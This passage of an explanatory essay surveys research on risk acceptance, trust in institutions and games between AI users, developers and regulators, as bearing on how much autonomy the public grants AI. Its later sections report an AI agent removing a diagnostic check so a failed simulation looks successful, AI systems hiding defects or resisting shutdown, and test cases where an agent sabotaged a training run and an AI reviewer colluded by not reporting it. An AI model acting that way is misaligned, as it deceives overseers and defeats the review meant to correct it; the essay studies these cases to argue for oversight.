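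Estimates of the benefits are just as fragile. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen showed that a valuation based on the industry's output would be $100 at most, though they did not claim that either figure was correct. If accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold difference in the estimated benefit changes the accepted risk a thousandfold. A regulator applying the equation to AI would have the same difficulty, since estimates of AI's value to society vary widely.

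A deeper objection is that past behaviour does not prove consent. Accident records show how many people died, but not what they believed about the danger or whether they had an alternative. Starr noticed, for example, that more people travelled by car as driving became safer, and took this as a social judgement about acceptable risk. Otway and Cohen pointed out that disposable income grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so people may have travelled more because they could afford cars. They concluded that a simple mathematical law of acceptable risk probably did not exist. Starr had attached caveats to the results, but Otway and Cohen thought that later writers were treating the results as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour.

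### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and said what level of risk would be acceptable for each. They considered most current risks too high, which is a problem for Starr's method because it assumes that society has already found an acceptable balance. Their ratings of current risks had little systematic relationship to their ratings of benefits, but they would accept higher risks from activities they considered more beneficial. The results therefore support Starr's general idea more than they support his exponent or his claim that existing risks reveal what people want.

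Questionnaires have their own weakness, since people can call the risk of driving unacceptable without having to give up their cars. But questionnaires can show why people react differently to two equally deadly technologies. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, report that acceptance depends on familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe, as well as on whether exposure is voluntary. Many of these characteristics are correlated, and statistical analysis reduces most of them to two factors: how much people dread a hazard and how well they think it is understood.

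Dread matters more than the other factor for how much autonomy the public permits. The more people dread a hazard, the more strictly they want the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk depend more on expected annual deaths. An AI company could therefore show that its system causes few deaths and still face demands for tight control, because the public is worried about something the death rate does not measure.

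The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths, and scientists expected few or no later cancer deaths, but it greatly damaged the American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that the accident mattered because people saw it as a sign of future trouble. People who had believed the reactors were under control now had a reason to doubt the engineers and officials who had told them so. Neither Starr's equation nor any formula based on the number of deaths would have predicted that reaction.

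### Where trust enters

Starr mentioned the influence of "authorities or dogma" on how people accept involuntary risks only as something that disturbs the relationship between benefit and risk. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) gave distrust a central role. It argues that disputes over risky technologies are a side effect of participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social changes that systematically destroy trust, rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality.

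Slovic also proposed the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In research on nuclear energy, people reported that bad events would affect their trust much more than good ones. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found the same pattern among 396 people in Britain asked about genetically modified food.

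In the previous section's running tally of successes and failures, asymmetry means that a failure has more weight than a success. If trust is at 0.75, for example, it takes three successes to make up for one failure when the two have equal weight, and six when failures count double. The surveys support giving failures more weight, but they do not establish how much more.

Some evidence suggests that trust is sturdier than the principle implies. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) used two surveys, on the nuclear power industry and the food supply, to examine whether people keep their existing trust when they get new information. Both the type of news and people's initial trust mattered. A trusted regulator may therefore survive an accident that a distrusted one would not, and years of good news may do little to increase trust in a distrusted company.

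Trust is also related to how risky people think a technology is. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, asked 1,070 people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands about 33 hazards, including nuclear power, vaccinations and bicycles, but not AI. Participants rated each hazard's risks and benefits to their country, and their confidence in the authorities regulating it. Trust one standard deviation higher was associated with perceived risk 0.16 standard deviations lower and perceived benefit 0.16 higher. These effects were small and varied considerably between hazards.

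An influential study of 90 students, published in 2000, found that trust mattered only when people felt they knew little about a hazard, which would make trust a substitute for knowledge. When Pauer and colleagues repeated the study with their much larger sample, trust was, if anything, slightly more closely related to perceived risk among people who felt well informed. In an exploratory analysis, trust mattered slightly more to people who felt they had little personal control over a hazard (−0.13 compared with −0.10). That might apply to people who are affected by an AI system they did not choose.

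None of this establishes that raising trust would make people see less risk. People may trust nuclear regulators because they already think nuclear power is safe. Siegrist (2021) reviewed the field in *Trust and Risk Perception* and concluded that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group, and that most of the studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about causes.

If trust does affect perceptions, it could enter Starr's equation on either side, by making a risk seem smaller or a benefit seem larger. The change in perceived benefit would have a much larger effect, because the equation cubes benefit. If people perceive a risk as 10% smaller, they will tolerate an actual risk about 11% higher, whereas if they perceive the benefit as 10% larger, they will tolerate a risk 33% higher. The cube is doubtful, but with any exponent above 1, trust would have a larger effect through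 perceived benefits than through perceived risks.

### Trust with open eyes

A large survey in China found that benefits were indeed the main route, and that trust did not always go with seeing less risk. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) used household interviews with adults across 31 provinces, conducted between October 2024 and February 2025. The main analysis covered 6,617 of the 10,294 valid responses, excluding people who answered "do not know" to important questions.

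The survey measured a general tendency to trust automated technology, in four parts. "Trusting stance" is a readiness to engage with such technology. The other three are beliefs that it is competent, that it means well (benevolence) and that it keeps to accepted principles (integrity). Respondents also rated six statements about the benefits of AI and eight about its risks, such as lost jobs and privacy violations. They then rated how acceptable they found eleven applications, from household robots to autonomous vehicles. All ratings used seven-point scales.

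The table gives regression coefficients from models that include all four parts of trust and also control for how well people understand AI.

| Part of trust | Perceived benefits | Perceived risks |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting stance | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Competence | +0.13 | No clear relationship |
| Benevolence | +0.03 | −0.20 |
| Integrity | +0.16 | No clear relationship |

Every part of trust was associated with seeing more benefit. Only trusting stance was also associated with seeing more risk, and both of its coefficients are tiny. The paper calls this combination "vigilant trust" and suggests that people who are open to AI pay more attention to it and so notice more of its benefits and risks. Benevolence was associated with seeing less risk, which fits the older view that trust reduces perceived risk, and this relationship was the strongest in the table.

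Part of the result may come from people who tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, since they would score high on trust, benefits and risks alike. The researchers checked for a single common factor and found that none accounted for most of the variation in the answers, but this is a weak test for a relationship as small as 0.07. Dropping everyone who answered "do not know" also removed over a third of the valid sample, probably including many of the people least familiar with AI.

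Perceived benefits were the strongest predictor of acceptance, with a coefficient of 0.30. Perceived risks had a positive coefficient of 0.06, so people who saw more risk were slightly more willing to accept AI. This held for the applications that most people had heard of but not for the least familiar ones. These people would not necessarily give AI more autonomy, because the acceptance question did not specify how much human supervision there would be. Someone might welcome a medical robot because a surgeon is supervising it.

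By contrast, when Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed 3,235 people in Britain and Japan in November 2024 for *Beyond the machine*, those who feared AI trusted it less, especially in Britain. They treated fear as a cause of distrust, whereas the Chinese study treated trust as a cause of perceived risk. Each survey questioned people only once, so neither can determine which comes first. But a model in which trust lowers perceived risk by the same amount in every country would not fit both sets of results.

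### How safe must a self-driving car be?

Researchers have quantified how safe people require one kind of AI system, the self-driving car, to be. Before they did so, some lawmakers and regulators considered allowing cars that were as safe as human drivers, or twice as safe, while others suggested anything from two to 100 times as safe. There was little evidence for any of these figures.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), the respondents lived in the Chinese city of Tianjin and judged traffic risks from either human-driven or self-driving cars. The survey expressed each risk as deaths per kilometre driven or deaths per head of population, and respondents could rate it as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable. Liu, Yang and Xu concluded that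 self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* applies this to a global rate of 17.4 traffic deaths per 100,000 and gives an acceptable rate for self-driving cars of about three to five. Dividing 17.4 by four and by five gives a slightly narrower range of 3.5 to 4.4.

Different people judged different scenarios, so the multiple comes from comparing groups, and respondents did not have to name it themselves. Liu and colleagues modelled the share of people who accept a risk as a logarithmic function of that risk:

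share accepting = a − b·log₁₀(R)

Each tenfold cut in risk therefore raises acceptance by the same number of percentage points, b. Suppose b is 20 points and, at any given level of risk, acceptance is 13 points lower for a self-driving car than for a human-driven one. To be accepted by as many people, the self-driving car must be safer by a factor of 10^(13/20), or about 4.5. If people were more sensitive to risk and b were 40, the same gap would require a factor of only about 2.1.

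These values for the gap and slope are invented, but any large multiple estimated this way can mean either that people strongly object to machines driving or that they barely respond to the numbers they are given. The second is a concern when the numbers are tiny fractions that few people have an intuition for. The multiple could also depend on what share of the public has to agree, unless the two curves have the same slope.

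Liu and colleagues called the results "not conclusive" because they came from one survey, and hoped to repeat it with more people in more countries. The respondents also had almost no experience of driverless cars, so their answers reflect opinion at that time and may not hold where people now see such cars every day.

People may also compare a self-driving car with themselves rather than with the average driver. In 2021 Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan attributed high safety demands partly to drivers' belief that they are better than average. A driver who thinks she is three times as safe as average would want a car to be at least that safe before letting it drive. Her demand is reasonable given her estimate, even though most drivers cannot be that good. This belief does not explain the demands of passengers and pedestrians who don't drive.

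### A safety multiple as a limit on autonomy

A demand for safety becomes a limit on autonomy when a car is better at some kinds of driving than others. If the public demands that a car be m times as safe as a human driver, the car may drive unsupervised only where it meets that standard:

A ≤ the share of driving for which (human risk ÷ car's risk) ≥ m

A self-driving car might be six times as safe as human drivers on motorways, three times as safe in suburbs and 1.5 times as safe in city centres. Motorways make up 30% of all driving, suburbs 50% and city centres 20%. If the public demands only equal safety (m = 1), the car can do all of this driving. If m is 2, it has to hand over in city centres and can do 80%. If m is 4.5, the car is just as capable but can drive alone only on motorways, so its permitted autonomy falls to 30%.

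This is an upper limit because a government can still forbid a car that meets the standard. On any one type of road, the limit is a threshold, since the car either qualifies or does not. Across all types of road, autonomy rises in steps as m falls.

The limit can also keep out cars that would save lives. Replacing all human driving with cars twice as safe would cut the death rate from 17.4 to 8.7 per 100,000, but a public that demanded cars four times as safe would refuse them. Policy researchers Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 for considering a looser rule allowing cars only slightly safer than the average human driver. Whether such a rule would save lives depends partly on the asymmetry of trust. Slightly safer cars would still have many fatal crashes, and if each one does lasting damage to public trust, an early launch could delay the wider use of much safer cars.

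Trust could affect this limit in two ways, though the estimate of four to five has no term for it. First, people who distrust the companies or regulators involved may demand a wider margin, m. Second, the public has to judge whether a car meets the standard from crash statistics that someone else has collected. If people suspect that a company reports only half of its crashes, a car has to look nine times as safe on paper to satisfy a demand for 4.5. Liu and colleagues gave their respondents the risks as facts, so their estimate leaves this doubt out. A company that let independent inspectors count its crashes might therefore gain permission for more autonomy without making its cars any safer.

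## Models of trust in institutions and demand for regulation

Once independent inspectors count a company's crashes, the public has to trust the inspectors more than the car. Several theories go further and hold that people's willingness to accept AI depends mostly on who makes its rules and whether anyone enforces them.

### People who are subject to AI

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) observe that most people are subject to AI rather than users of it. A bank or a benefits office runs the system, and the people it affects may not know it exists. Models of trust usually assume that a person can judge how trustworthy a system is, decide whether to accept the risk, and act on that decision. Knowles and Richards argue that the public can't reliably do any of these. A loan applicant lacks the expertise to assess the bank's model and the time to assess every other system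 that affects her. If she distrusts one, she usually can't opt out.

They therefore expect public distrust to put little market pressure on AI companies. If they are right, distrust limits what AI systems are allowed to do less through people refusing to buy than through voting, lawsuits or regulators' fear of a backlash.

On this account, people can form a view of "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules that organisations must follow when they build and use AI, and how those rules are enforced. Trusting this institution differs from trusting the companies. Following the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards look for signs that outsiders can read (as patients take a white coat to mean a doctor), norms that people believe in because they see rule-breakers punished, and enough power to punish them. They found too little of each in AI. Companies and governments had published many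 ethical principles, but compliance was voluntary. Maggetti (2026) notes in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* that the EU's AI Act has since added requirements such as transparency and human oversight.

Knowles and Richards propose that developers write documentation for expert auditors who can reject a system. The auditors' decisions would build up like case law, and the public would rely on their verdicts. They argue that explaining to the public how a model works could reduce trust, because it implies that individuals are expected to check it themselves. Maggetti describes one study in which detailed information about an AI's workings did sometimes backfire, but it did so by confusing people.

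Knowles and Richards give no equation, but a simple calculation shows why trusting auditors could be enough. Suppose a share h of AI systems is harmful, and auditors remove a share d of the harmful systems and none of the safe ones. The chance that a remaining system is safe is then

(1 − h)/(1 − hd)

If 20 of every 100 systems are harmful and there are no audits, 80% of the available systems are harmless. If auditors catch and remove 90% of the harmful ones, that share rises to about 98%, and people can rely on that figure without knowing anything about a particular system.

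However, the public sees only how many systems regulators withdraw, not h or d. Suppose withdrawals double, from 9 in every 100 systems to 18. If regulators now catch 90% of the same 20 harmful systems instead of 45%, the harmful share of the remaining systems falls from 12% to 2%. But if they still catch 45% and there are now 40 harmful systems, it rises to 27%. Knowles and Richards recommend publicising withdrawals to show that enforcement works. People who already suspect the industry could take the same news as evidence that AI is getting worse, and Slovic's asymmetry principle suggests that bad news would affect trust more than good news.

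The argument is also only about trust, so applying it to permitted autonomy requires assuming that people will let a well-policed system do more without human approval.

### Competence and duty

Auditors can fail because they lack the skill or because they don't try. Freudenburg uses the word "recreancy" for an institution's failure to carry out its duties with enough vigour to merit the trust society places in it. In *Risk and Recreancy*, Freudenburg (1993) urged researchers to study the institutions that manage risk, since most were studying the individuals who perceive it. In *Risk, responsibility and recreancy*, Freudenburg (2001) pointed out that the risk of death had fallen greatly over a century while public concern about risk had grown, and suggested that specialisation might explain both, because specialists have made life safer but everyone now depends on strangers to do their jobs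 properly.

Stephen Sapp and colleagues developed this into the recreancy theorem, which is a hypothesis about public opinion rather than a mathematical theorem. As Harper and Weber (2023), in *Fiduciary Responsibility*, explain, it holds that trust in an institution depends on its perceived competence and on people's confidence that it will act with integrity, or "fiduciary responsibility". A simple version in symbols would be

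T = w_C·C + w_F·F

where C is perceived competence, F is perceived fiduciary responsibility, and the weights measure how much each counts.

One estimate gives integrity far more weight. The Center for Food Integrity, an American group with links to the food industry, reports that its research with Sapp, published in 2010, found shared values to be "three-to-five times more important than competence" in building trust. With a ratio of four, w_F is 0.8 and w_C is 0.2. Raising perceived competence from 0.5 to 0.9 then adds 0.08 to trust, the same as raising perceived integrity by 0.1. An AI company might therefore gain more trust by no longer hiding its mistakes than by spending years improving accuracy.

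The ratio is weak evidence about AI, though, because it concerns food and comes from the group's summary of its own research. "Shared values" are also not quite the same as fiduciary responsibility, since a regulator can do its duty towards people whose values it doesn't share.

Research on government surveillance is closer to automated decisions. *Public support for government use of network surveillance* applied the recreancy theorem to a survey of 1,488 American adults and found that people wanted surveillance to serve social justice more than their own interests. *The effect of cultural values and institutional trust on public perceptions* (Kao and Sapp, 2022) used a nationwide American survey and found that people with more trust in institutions thought surveillance would be fairer to minorities and supported it more. But neither survey covered how much people would let a machine decide.

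Harper and Weber apply the theorem to automated decisions such as approving loans and predicting crime. They argue that people will accept a risky technology if the institution is technically competent, the technology helps with a problem of public concern, and the institution uses it with integrity. They concentrate on the stage after a model has made its prediction, when the institution acts on it. A police force with an accurate crime forecast could still lose trust by secretly using it to target particular neighbourhoods. In their case study of predictive policing in Los Angeles, they conclude that the police department failed in its fiduciary responsibility in several ways. They give no weights for competence and integrity in automated decisions.

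Harper and Weber want much of this process to happen in public, whereas Knowles and Richards would leave inspection to auditors. They disagree partly about what to disclose. A police force could tell residents who uses a forecast, for what purpose and with what results, without explaining how the model calculates it. Knowles and Richards also think records of why people judged a system good enough would support accountability better than a simplified explanation of how it works.

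### Why people want regulation from officials they distrust

If trust in overseers were all that mattered, people with corrupt governments should want less regulation. They often want more. Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, built a model to explain why. It concerns business in general and does not mention AI. Events happen in this order:

1. Families raise their children to be civic or uncivic. Each person then learns how productive they would be as an entrepreneur, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. Routine work produces 0. Uncivic entrepreneurs also impose a harm, e, on society, for example through pollution, and e is greater than 1. Civic entrepreneurs do no harm and produce very slightly more.
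2. Society votes on whether to regulate who may open a business, and chooses whichever policy gives more output after subtracting the harm.
3. If there is regulation, officials decide each application. They come from the same population as everyone else and cannot tell civic applicants from uncivic ones. Civic officials refuse everybody. Uncivic officials sell permission, but civic applicants won't pay.

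An uncivic official who charges a bribe b gets it only from uncivic applicants whose productivity exceeds b. The official's expected income is therefore proportional to b(1 − b), which is highest when b = 1/2.

If q is the share of people who are civic, and we ignore their slight extra output, society's net output is

without regulation: 1/2 − (1 − q)e

with regulation: ½(1 − q)²(3/4 − e)

Without regulation, everyone opens a business, average productivity is 1/2, and each uncivic entrepreneur does harm e. With regulation, a business opens only when an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official, which happens with probability (1 − q)². The applicant must also be in the more productive half, where average productivity is 3/4.

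The table gives the results when e = 1.5.

| Share who are civic | Net output without regulation | Net output with regulation | Society's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | −0.38 | Regulation |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.09 | Regulation |
| 80% | 0.20 | −0.02 | No regulation |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | No regulation |

Voters switch from regulation to no regulation when about 63% of people are civic. In the top row, every official is corrupt, but voters still choose regulation because the bribe keeps the less productive half of entrepreneurs out of business. This halves the harm and reduces output only a little. A complete ban would be better, since net output would be 0 instead of negative, so people want more control than they have. They can want this without trusting officials, as long as they think unregulated business would be worse.

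This result depends on the size of the bribe. If corrupt officials charged almost nothing, nearly every uncivic applicant would pay, and regulation would prevent almost no harm in a wholly uncivic society.

The model has two stable equilibria because families choose how to raise their children based on the policy they expect. If they expect no regulation, a civic upbringing pays slightly better. If they expect regulation, an uncivic child can bribe their way into business and collect bribes as an official, for an average gain of 3(1 − q)/8 over a civic child. A society that starts above the switching point becomes entirely civic and unregulated, and one that starts below it becomes entirely uncivic and regulated. Everyone is worse off in the uncivic society, but no family gains by changing alone, because it would give up the gain from an uncivic upbringing and barely reduce the total harm.

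### Evidence from countries and individuals

Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries, measuring distrust by the share of people who said that "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". Distrust alone accounted for about a third of the variation in the logarithm of the number of steps needed to open a business. After controlling for income, education and population, they found that ten percentage points more distrust went with about 15% more steps.

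Other comparisons were weaker. Distrust accounted for only 11% of the variation in the rigidity of employment law, and it did not correlate with regulation among poor countries. Some formerly communist countries had high distrust and little regulation. Aghion and colleagues reply that these countries had not yet reached equilibrium, but that could explain almost any exception.

Surveys of individuals come closer to testing why people want regulation. Among more than 60,000 respondents, those who distrusted major companies scored 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of support for government responsibility, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance. Distrust of civil servants made no clear difference. In formerly communist countries in 2006, people who distrusted the government were about three percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy than those who trusted it.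 The gap was nearly eight points for distrust of foreign companies. These results fit the idea that people can want government control even when they distrust the government.

Aghion and colleagues used the end of communism to study how regulation affects trust. In their model, loosening state control in a low-trust society increases corruption and reduces trust further. In the formerly communist countries, 81% of households said corruption had grown since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by more than 12 percentage points relative to other countries in the study. Distrust of other people and of companies rose too, but these increases could be due to chance, so Aghion and colleagues go too far when they say the findings confirm all their predictions about the transition. They are more careful about whether distrust causes regulation, describing their evidence as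 consistent with this, not as proof.

### From opening a business to running an AI

Any application of this model to AI is an inference. AI companies would take the place of entrepreneurs, and permission to run a system without human approval would take the place of permission to open a business. People who distrusted the companies would then vote for tighter limits on autonomy, even if they thought the regulators were incompetent or corrupt. This would explain how public distrust could lower permitted autonomy, A, but trust in the system or its regulator might matter much less than trust in the companies.

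Knowles and Richards expect well-enforced rules to build trust, whereas in Aghion and colleagues' model, regulation makes people less civic. They differ partly because honest officials in the model can't tell good businesses from bad ones and have to refuse both, so being civic isn't worthwhile.

If, unlike in the paper, audits let honest officials identify and admit civic applicants, a civic person would get into business whenever they met an honest official, for an average gain of q/2. An uncivic person would still gain 3(1 − q)/8 from bribery. Even under regulation, civic people would gain more than uncivic people whenever q was above 3/7, or about 43%. Audits of AI might therefore build trust where many officials are already honest, but do little where few are.

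### Is trust the wrong variable?

People learned to delegate by dealing with other people, who have something to lose. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that this experience is a poor guide to AI. A scientist who removes a diagnostic check to make a failed simulation look successful knows she is risking her career. An AI agent told to get the simulation to finish might remove the same check without any such risk. Engineers can retrain the agent or shut it down, but DeBardeleben does not consider this accountability, because the agent has no personal stake in the outcome. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around it, a mismatch DeBardeleben calls "accountability asymmetry".

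One reply is that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either, and the law holds companies responsible instead. DeBardeleben agrees that penalties give companies a reason to prevent harm, but points out that deciding who pays after a failure does not stop the harmful action beforehand. Making AI systems fear punishment could backfire, because a system that wanted to keep its authority might hide its defects or resist shutdown.

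It can still be reasonable to rely on an AI even though it has no career to lose. People rely on bridges and vaccines because of their records and the institutions that test them. But people need different grounds for relying on an AI than on a person. In Utah, a careless physician can lose her licence. Doctronic's chatbot has no licence, but the company can lose its agreement with the state, so patients have more reason to trust this arrangement than to trust the chatbot as they would a doctor.

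DeBardeleben also describes Anthropic's launch of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026. Anthropic reported low levels of misaligned behaviour but warned that the models' hacking abilities could do serious damage without safeguards, so it gave only approved users access to Mythos, the less restricted model. The US government later barred foreign nationals from both models for a time. These measures limited access rather than autonomy, but they fit the idea that high stakes can keep permission low even when a system seems to behave well.

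Another objection is that people are sometimes right to distrust a system that passes every test. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical health insurer that uses AI to predict customers' illnesses and raise their premiums. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, customers have reason to distrust it because the insurer profits from overestimating their risks. Mohsin and colleagues' formula could still give the system a high trust score for its explanations and performance. The recreancy theorem fits this case better because the customers doubt the insurer's integrity rather than its competence.

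Paaßen and colleagues also question whether it makes sense to ask affected people for trust at all. They draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished risks, which people take through their own decisions, from dangers, which others or nature impose on them. Pirates are a risk to a sailor who chooses to cross the Atlantic but a danger to someone forced aboard. Luhmann connected trust only with risk. On this view, the insurer can trust its AI, but customers can't, because they didn't decide to use it.

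This would rule out public trust as most surveys measure it. But what customers expect from the insurer still affects whether they complain, sue or vote for tighter rules, so a model of permission needs a variable for that expectation, even if Luhmann would not call it trust.

Paaßen and colleagues use "healthy distrust" to mean justified wariness about a particular use of AI, which can exist alongside trust in the same system. They acknowledge that this distrust may delay useful systems, and that many people lack the knowledge or power to act on it. A welfare applicant, for example, may have to accept a system she distrusts. They think the delay is often worthwhile, given AI's record of discrimination and surveillance, and that institutions may need to act where individuals can't.

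These arguments are mostly about how much people should trust AI, so they leave open whether trust limits autonomy in practice. But they give policymakers a reason not to make trust itself the goal. If autonomy depended only on trust, a campaign that made people trust an unsafe system would give it more freedom to do harm. Maggetti contrasts blind trust with "watchful trust", which people combine with oversight.

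### Limiting what the system can do

DeBardeleben addresses accountability asymmetry by limiting the system's authority. The organisation first assesses the risk, then gives the agent only the permissions its task needs. Someone or something other than the agent reviews its proposals, and people can see and undo what it does. Controls become stricter as the agent gains power to make changes, especially ones that are hard to reverse. DeBardeleben calls this "structural trust" and defines trust as willingness to delegate under uncertainty once someone has assessed and bounded the risk.

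Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one of every 100 actions, and each mistake costs $10,000. The expected loss is $100 per action. If an independent reviewer catches 90% of mistakes in time, and staff can recover 80% of the loss from the rest, the expected loss falls to $2. An organisation that will accept an expected loss of $5 per action could then let the agent work without human approval, even if its opinion of the agent has not changed.

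This works only if the reviewer is independent. DeBardeleben describes simulated tests by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the agent's record but declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. If shared blind spots like this meant the reviewer caught only 30% of mistakes, the expected loss in the example would be $14, and the organisation should not let the agent act alone. Controls are also of limited use if the organisation has badly underestimated the risk.

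With such controls, the inequality A ≤ g(T, S) can still hold, but its inputs change. S, the stakes, falls because mistakes do less damage, and T becomes trust in the people who design and run the controls. The public usually can't test the reviewer as an organisation can, and people who doubt it have good reason to want human approval back. Trust therefore still matters for public permission, even if nobody trusts the AI itself.

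It may be hard to detect this kind of trust in opinion polls. Some polls ask which bodies people would trust to oversee AI, but supporting government regulation is different from trusting the government. If Aghion and colleagues' reasoning applies to AI, a large majority for regulation could mean that people trust the government, or that they distrust it but fear unregulated companies more.

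## Games between users, developers and regulators

The calculation about auditors in the previous section assumed a fixed share of harmful AI systems. But developers decide how much to spend on safety, and that may depend on how closely people watch their systems. If people who trust a system stop watching it, their trust could make the system less safe. Several models from evolutionary game theory cover this possibility.

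Evolutionary game theory describes populations whose members each follow a rule, called a strategy, and earn a payoff that depends on the strategies of the others they meet. Members occasionally compare their payoff with another member's and may copy that member's strategy. Strategies with higher payoffs therefore spread, even if nobody has worked out which is best. Most of the models below set the chance of copying at 1/(1 + e^(−βG)), where G is how much more the other member earns and β is how strongly members respond to the difference. With β = 0.1, a common choice, a member who earns 3 copies one who earns 3.5 with a probability of only about 51%, so a better strategy spreads slowly and luck matters. Members also occasionally try a strategy at random, so strategies that have died out can return.

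### Trust as checking less

In many games, trust means cooperating or adopting a product, so these games can't show whether trust causes either. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead defines trust as reduced monitoring. Checking what a partner has done lowers a player's payoff, and players trust a partner to the extent that they stop checking. An observer can count checks without knowing what anyone is thinking, so the definition applies to both people and AI systems.

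Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, used this kind of measure on six language models. In each game, four agents tried to escape from a room by assembling a four-part password. Checking a teammate's part cost a coin and submitting a wrong password was fatal, but if nobody submitted one, the game eliminated an agent at random. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version that remembered nothing from earlier games. With a teammate who was always right, four of the six models cut their checking by about 60–85%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, but Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 6.2 to 5.7. The checking did not protect Gemini 2.5 Flash, since 99% of its deaths came from the random eliminations.

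Chen also found that two failures in a row made the Claude models much more suspicious of a teammate than two failures far apart. The running tallies described earlier would not predict this. A simple tally counts only the number of failures, and a tally with forgetting would give more weight to the spread-out failures, because one of them was more recent.

If trust is defined as reduced monitoring, measured trust can rise simply because checking has become more expensive, even if no one expects better behaviour. A patient who can't afford a second opinion would count as trusting her doctor. Chen's model avoids this problem because a check costs the same with and without memory.

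### Users who check and users who don't

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, apply this definition to people who use AI and the developers who make it. Each user deals with one developer for r rounds, and the developer's product is either safe or unsafe throughout. Users follow one of five strategies:

| Strategy | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Always adopt | Uses the system every round and never checks |
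| Never adopt | Refuses the system |
| Always check (tit-for-tat) | Uses the system at first, checks every round, and stops using it if it was unsafe |
| Trust after a good record | Always checks until the system has been safe for several rounds in a row, then keeps using it and checks only occasionally |
| Give up after a bad record | Always checks until the system has been unsafe for several rounds in a row, then stops using it and checks only occasionally |

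A user gains b_u from a round with a safe system and μb_u from a round with an unsafe one. The unsafe system does net harm if μ is negative, and is useful but less so than the safe one if μ is between 0 and 1. Each check lowers the user's payoff by ε. The developer earns b_c per round when someone uses its product. Safety costs the developer c, and it pays a penalty v, such as a fine or legal liability, when its unsafe product is in use. The regulator is not a player in the game.

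The table shows average payoffs per round, where m is the average cost of checking for someone who checks every round at first and only occasionally after that.

| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe system | User's payoff, unsafe system | Safe developer's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | b_u | μb_u | b_c − c | b_c − v |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −c | 0 |
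| Always check | b_u − ε | μb_u/r − ε | b_c − c | (b_c − v)/r |
| Trust after a good record | b_u − m | μb_u/r − ε | b_c − c | (b_c − v)/r |
| Give up after a bad record | b_u − ε | μb_u/r − m | b_c − c | (b_c − v)/r |

Suppose the developer's benefit is 4 per round, safety costs 1, the penalty for being unsafe is 0.5 and there are ten rounds. If users never check, a safe developer earns 4 − 1 = 3 per round and an unsafe one earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. If users always check, a safe developer still earns 3 per round, but an unsafe one earns 3.5 in the first round, loses the customer and earns nothing afterwards, so it averages 0.35 per round over the ten rounds.

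Checking is effective because users and developers deal with each other repeatedly. A user checks only after using the system, so the check can't prevent harm in that round, but the developer can lose the next nine sales. In a single round, an unsafe developer would earn 3.5 whether or not the user checks. For users who check, Bashir and colleagues' formula implies that the penalty needed shrinks as relationships get longer, because an unsafe developer has more future sales to lose, although they suggest that penalties need to grow.

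### Why safety leads people to stop checking

In an example from the user's side, the benefit is 4, the checking cost is 0.5 and μ = −0.2, so the user loses 0.8 in each round with an unsafe system. The two strategies with a threshold switch after three rounds and then check a quarter of the time, as in the paper's simulations.

| User's strategy | Payoff with a safe developer | Payoff with an unsafe developer |
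|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4.00 | −0.80 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Always check | 3.50 | −0.58 |
| Trust after a good record | 3.76 | −0.58 |
| Give up after a bad record | 3.50 | −0.32 |

If every developer is safe, checking costs money and finds nothing. Users who never check earn the most, so others copy them. Users keep abandoning checks even after some developers become unsafe. With these numbers, none of the three checking strategies beats "always adopt" until about half of all developers are unsafe.

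Developers respond much sooner. If a share x of users never check and all the others use one of the checking strategies, an unsafe developer earns

3.5x + 0.35(1 − x)

which exceeds the safe developer's 3 once x passes about 84%. Safety therefore needs only about one user in six to keep checking, but each user has a reason to leave it to someone else. Checkers protect everyone by making unsafe products unprofitable, and they bear the whole cost themselves.

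A larger penalty lets more people stop checking:

| Penalty (v) | Share of users who can stop checking before unsafe development pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.75 | 91% |
| 1 or more | 100% |

When nobody checks, a safe developer earns b_c − c and an unsafe one earns b_c − v. Safety pays better only if

b_c − c > b_c − v, or v > c

The penalty must therefore exceed the cost of safety. Below that level, a society can become so trusting that it makes safety unprofitable.

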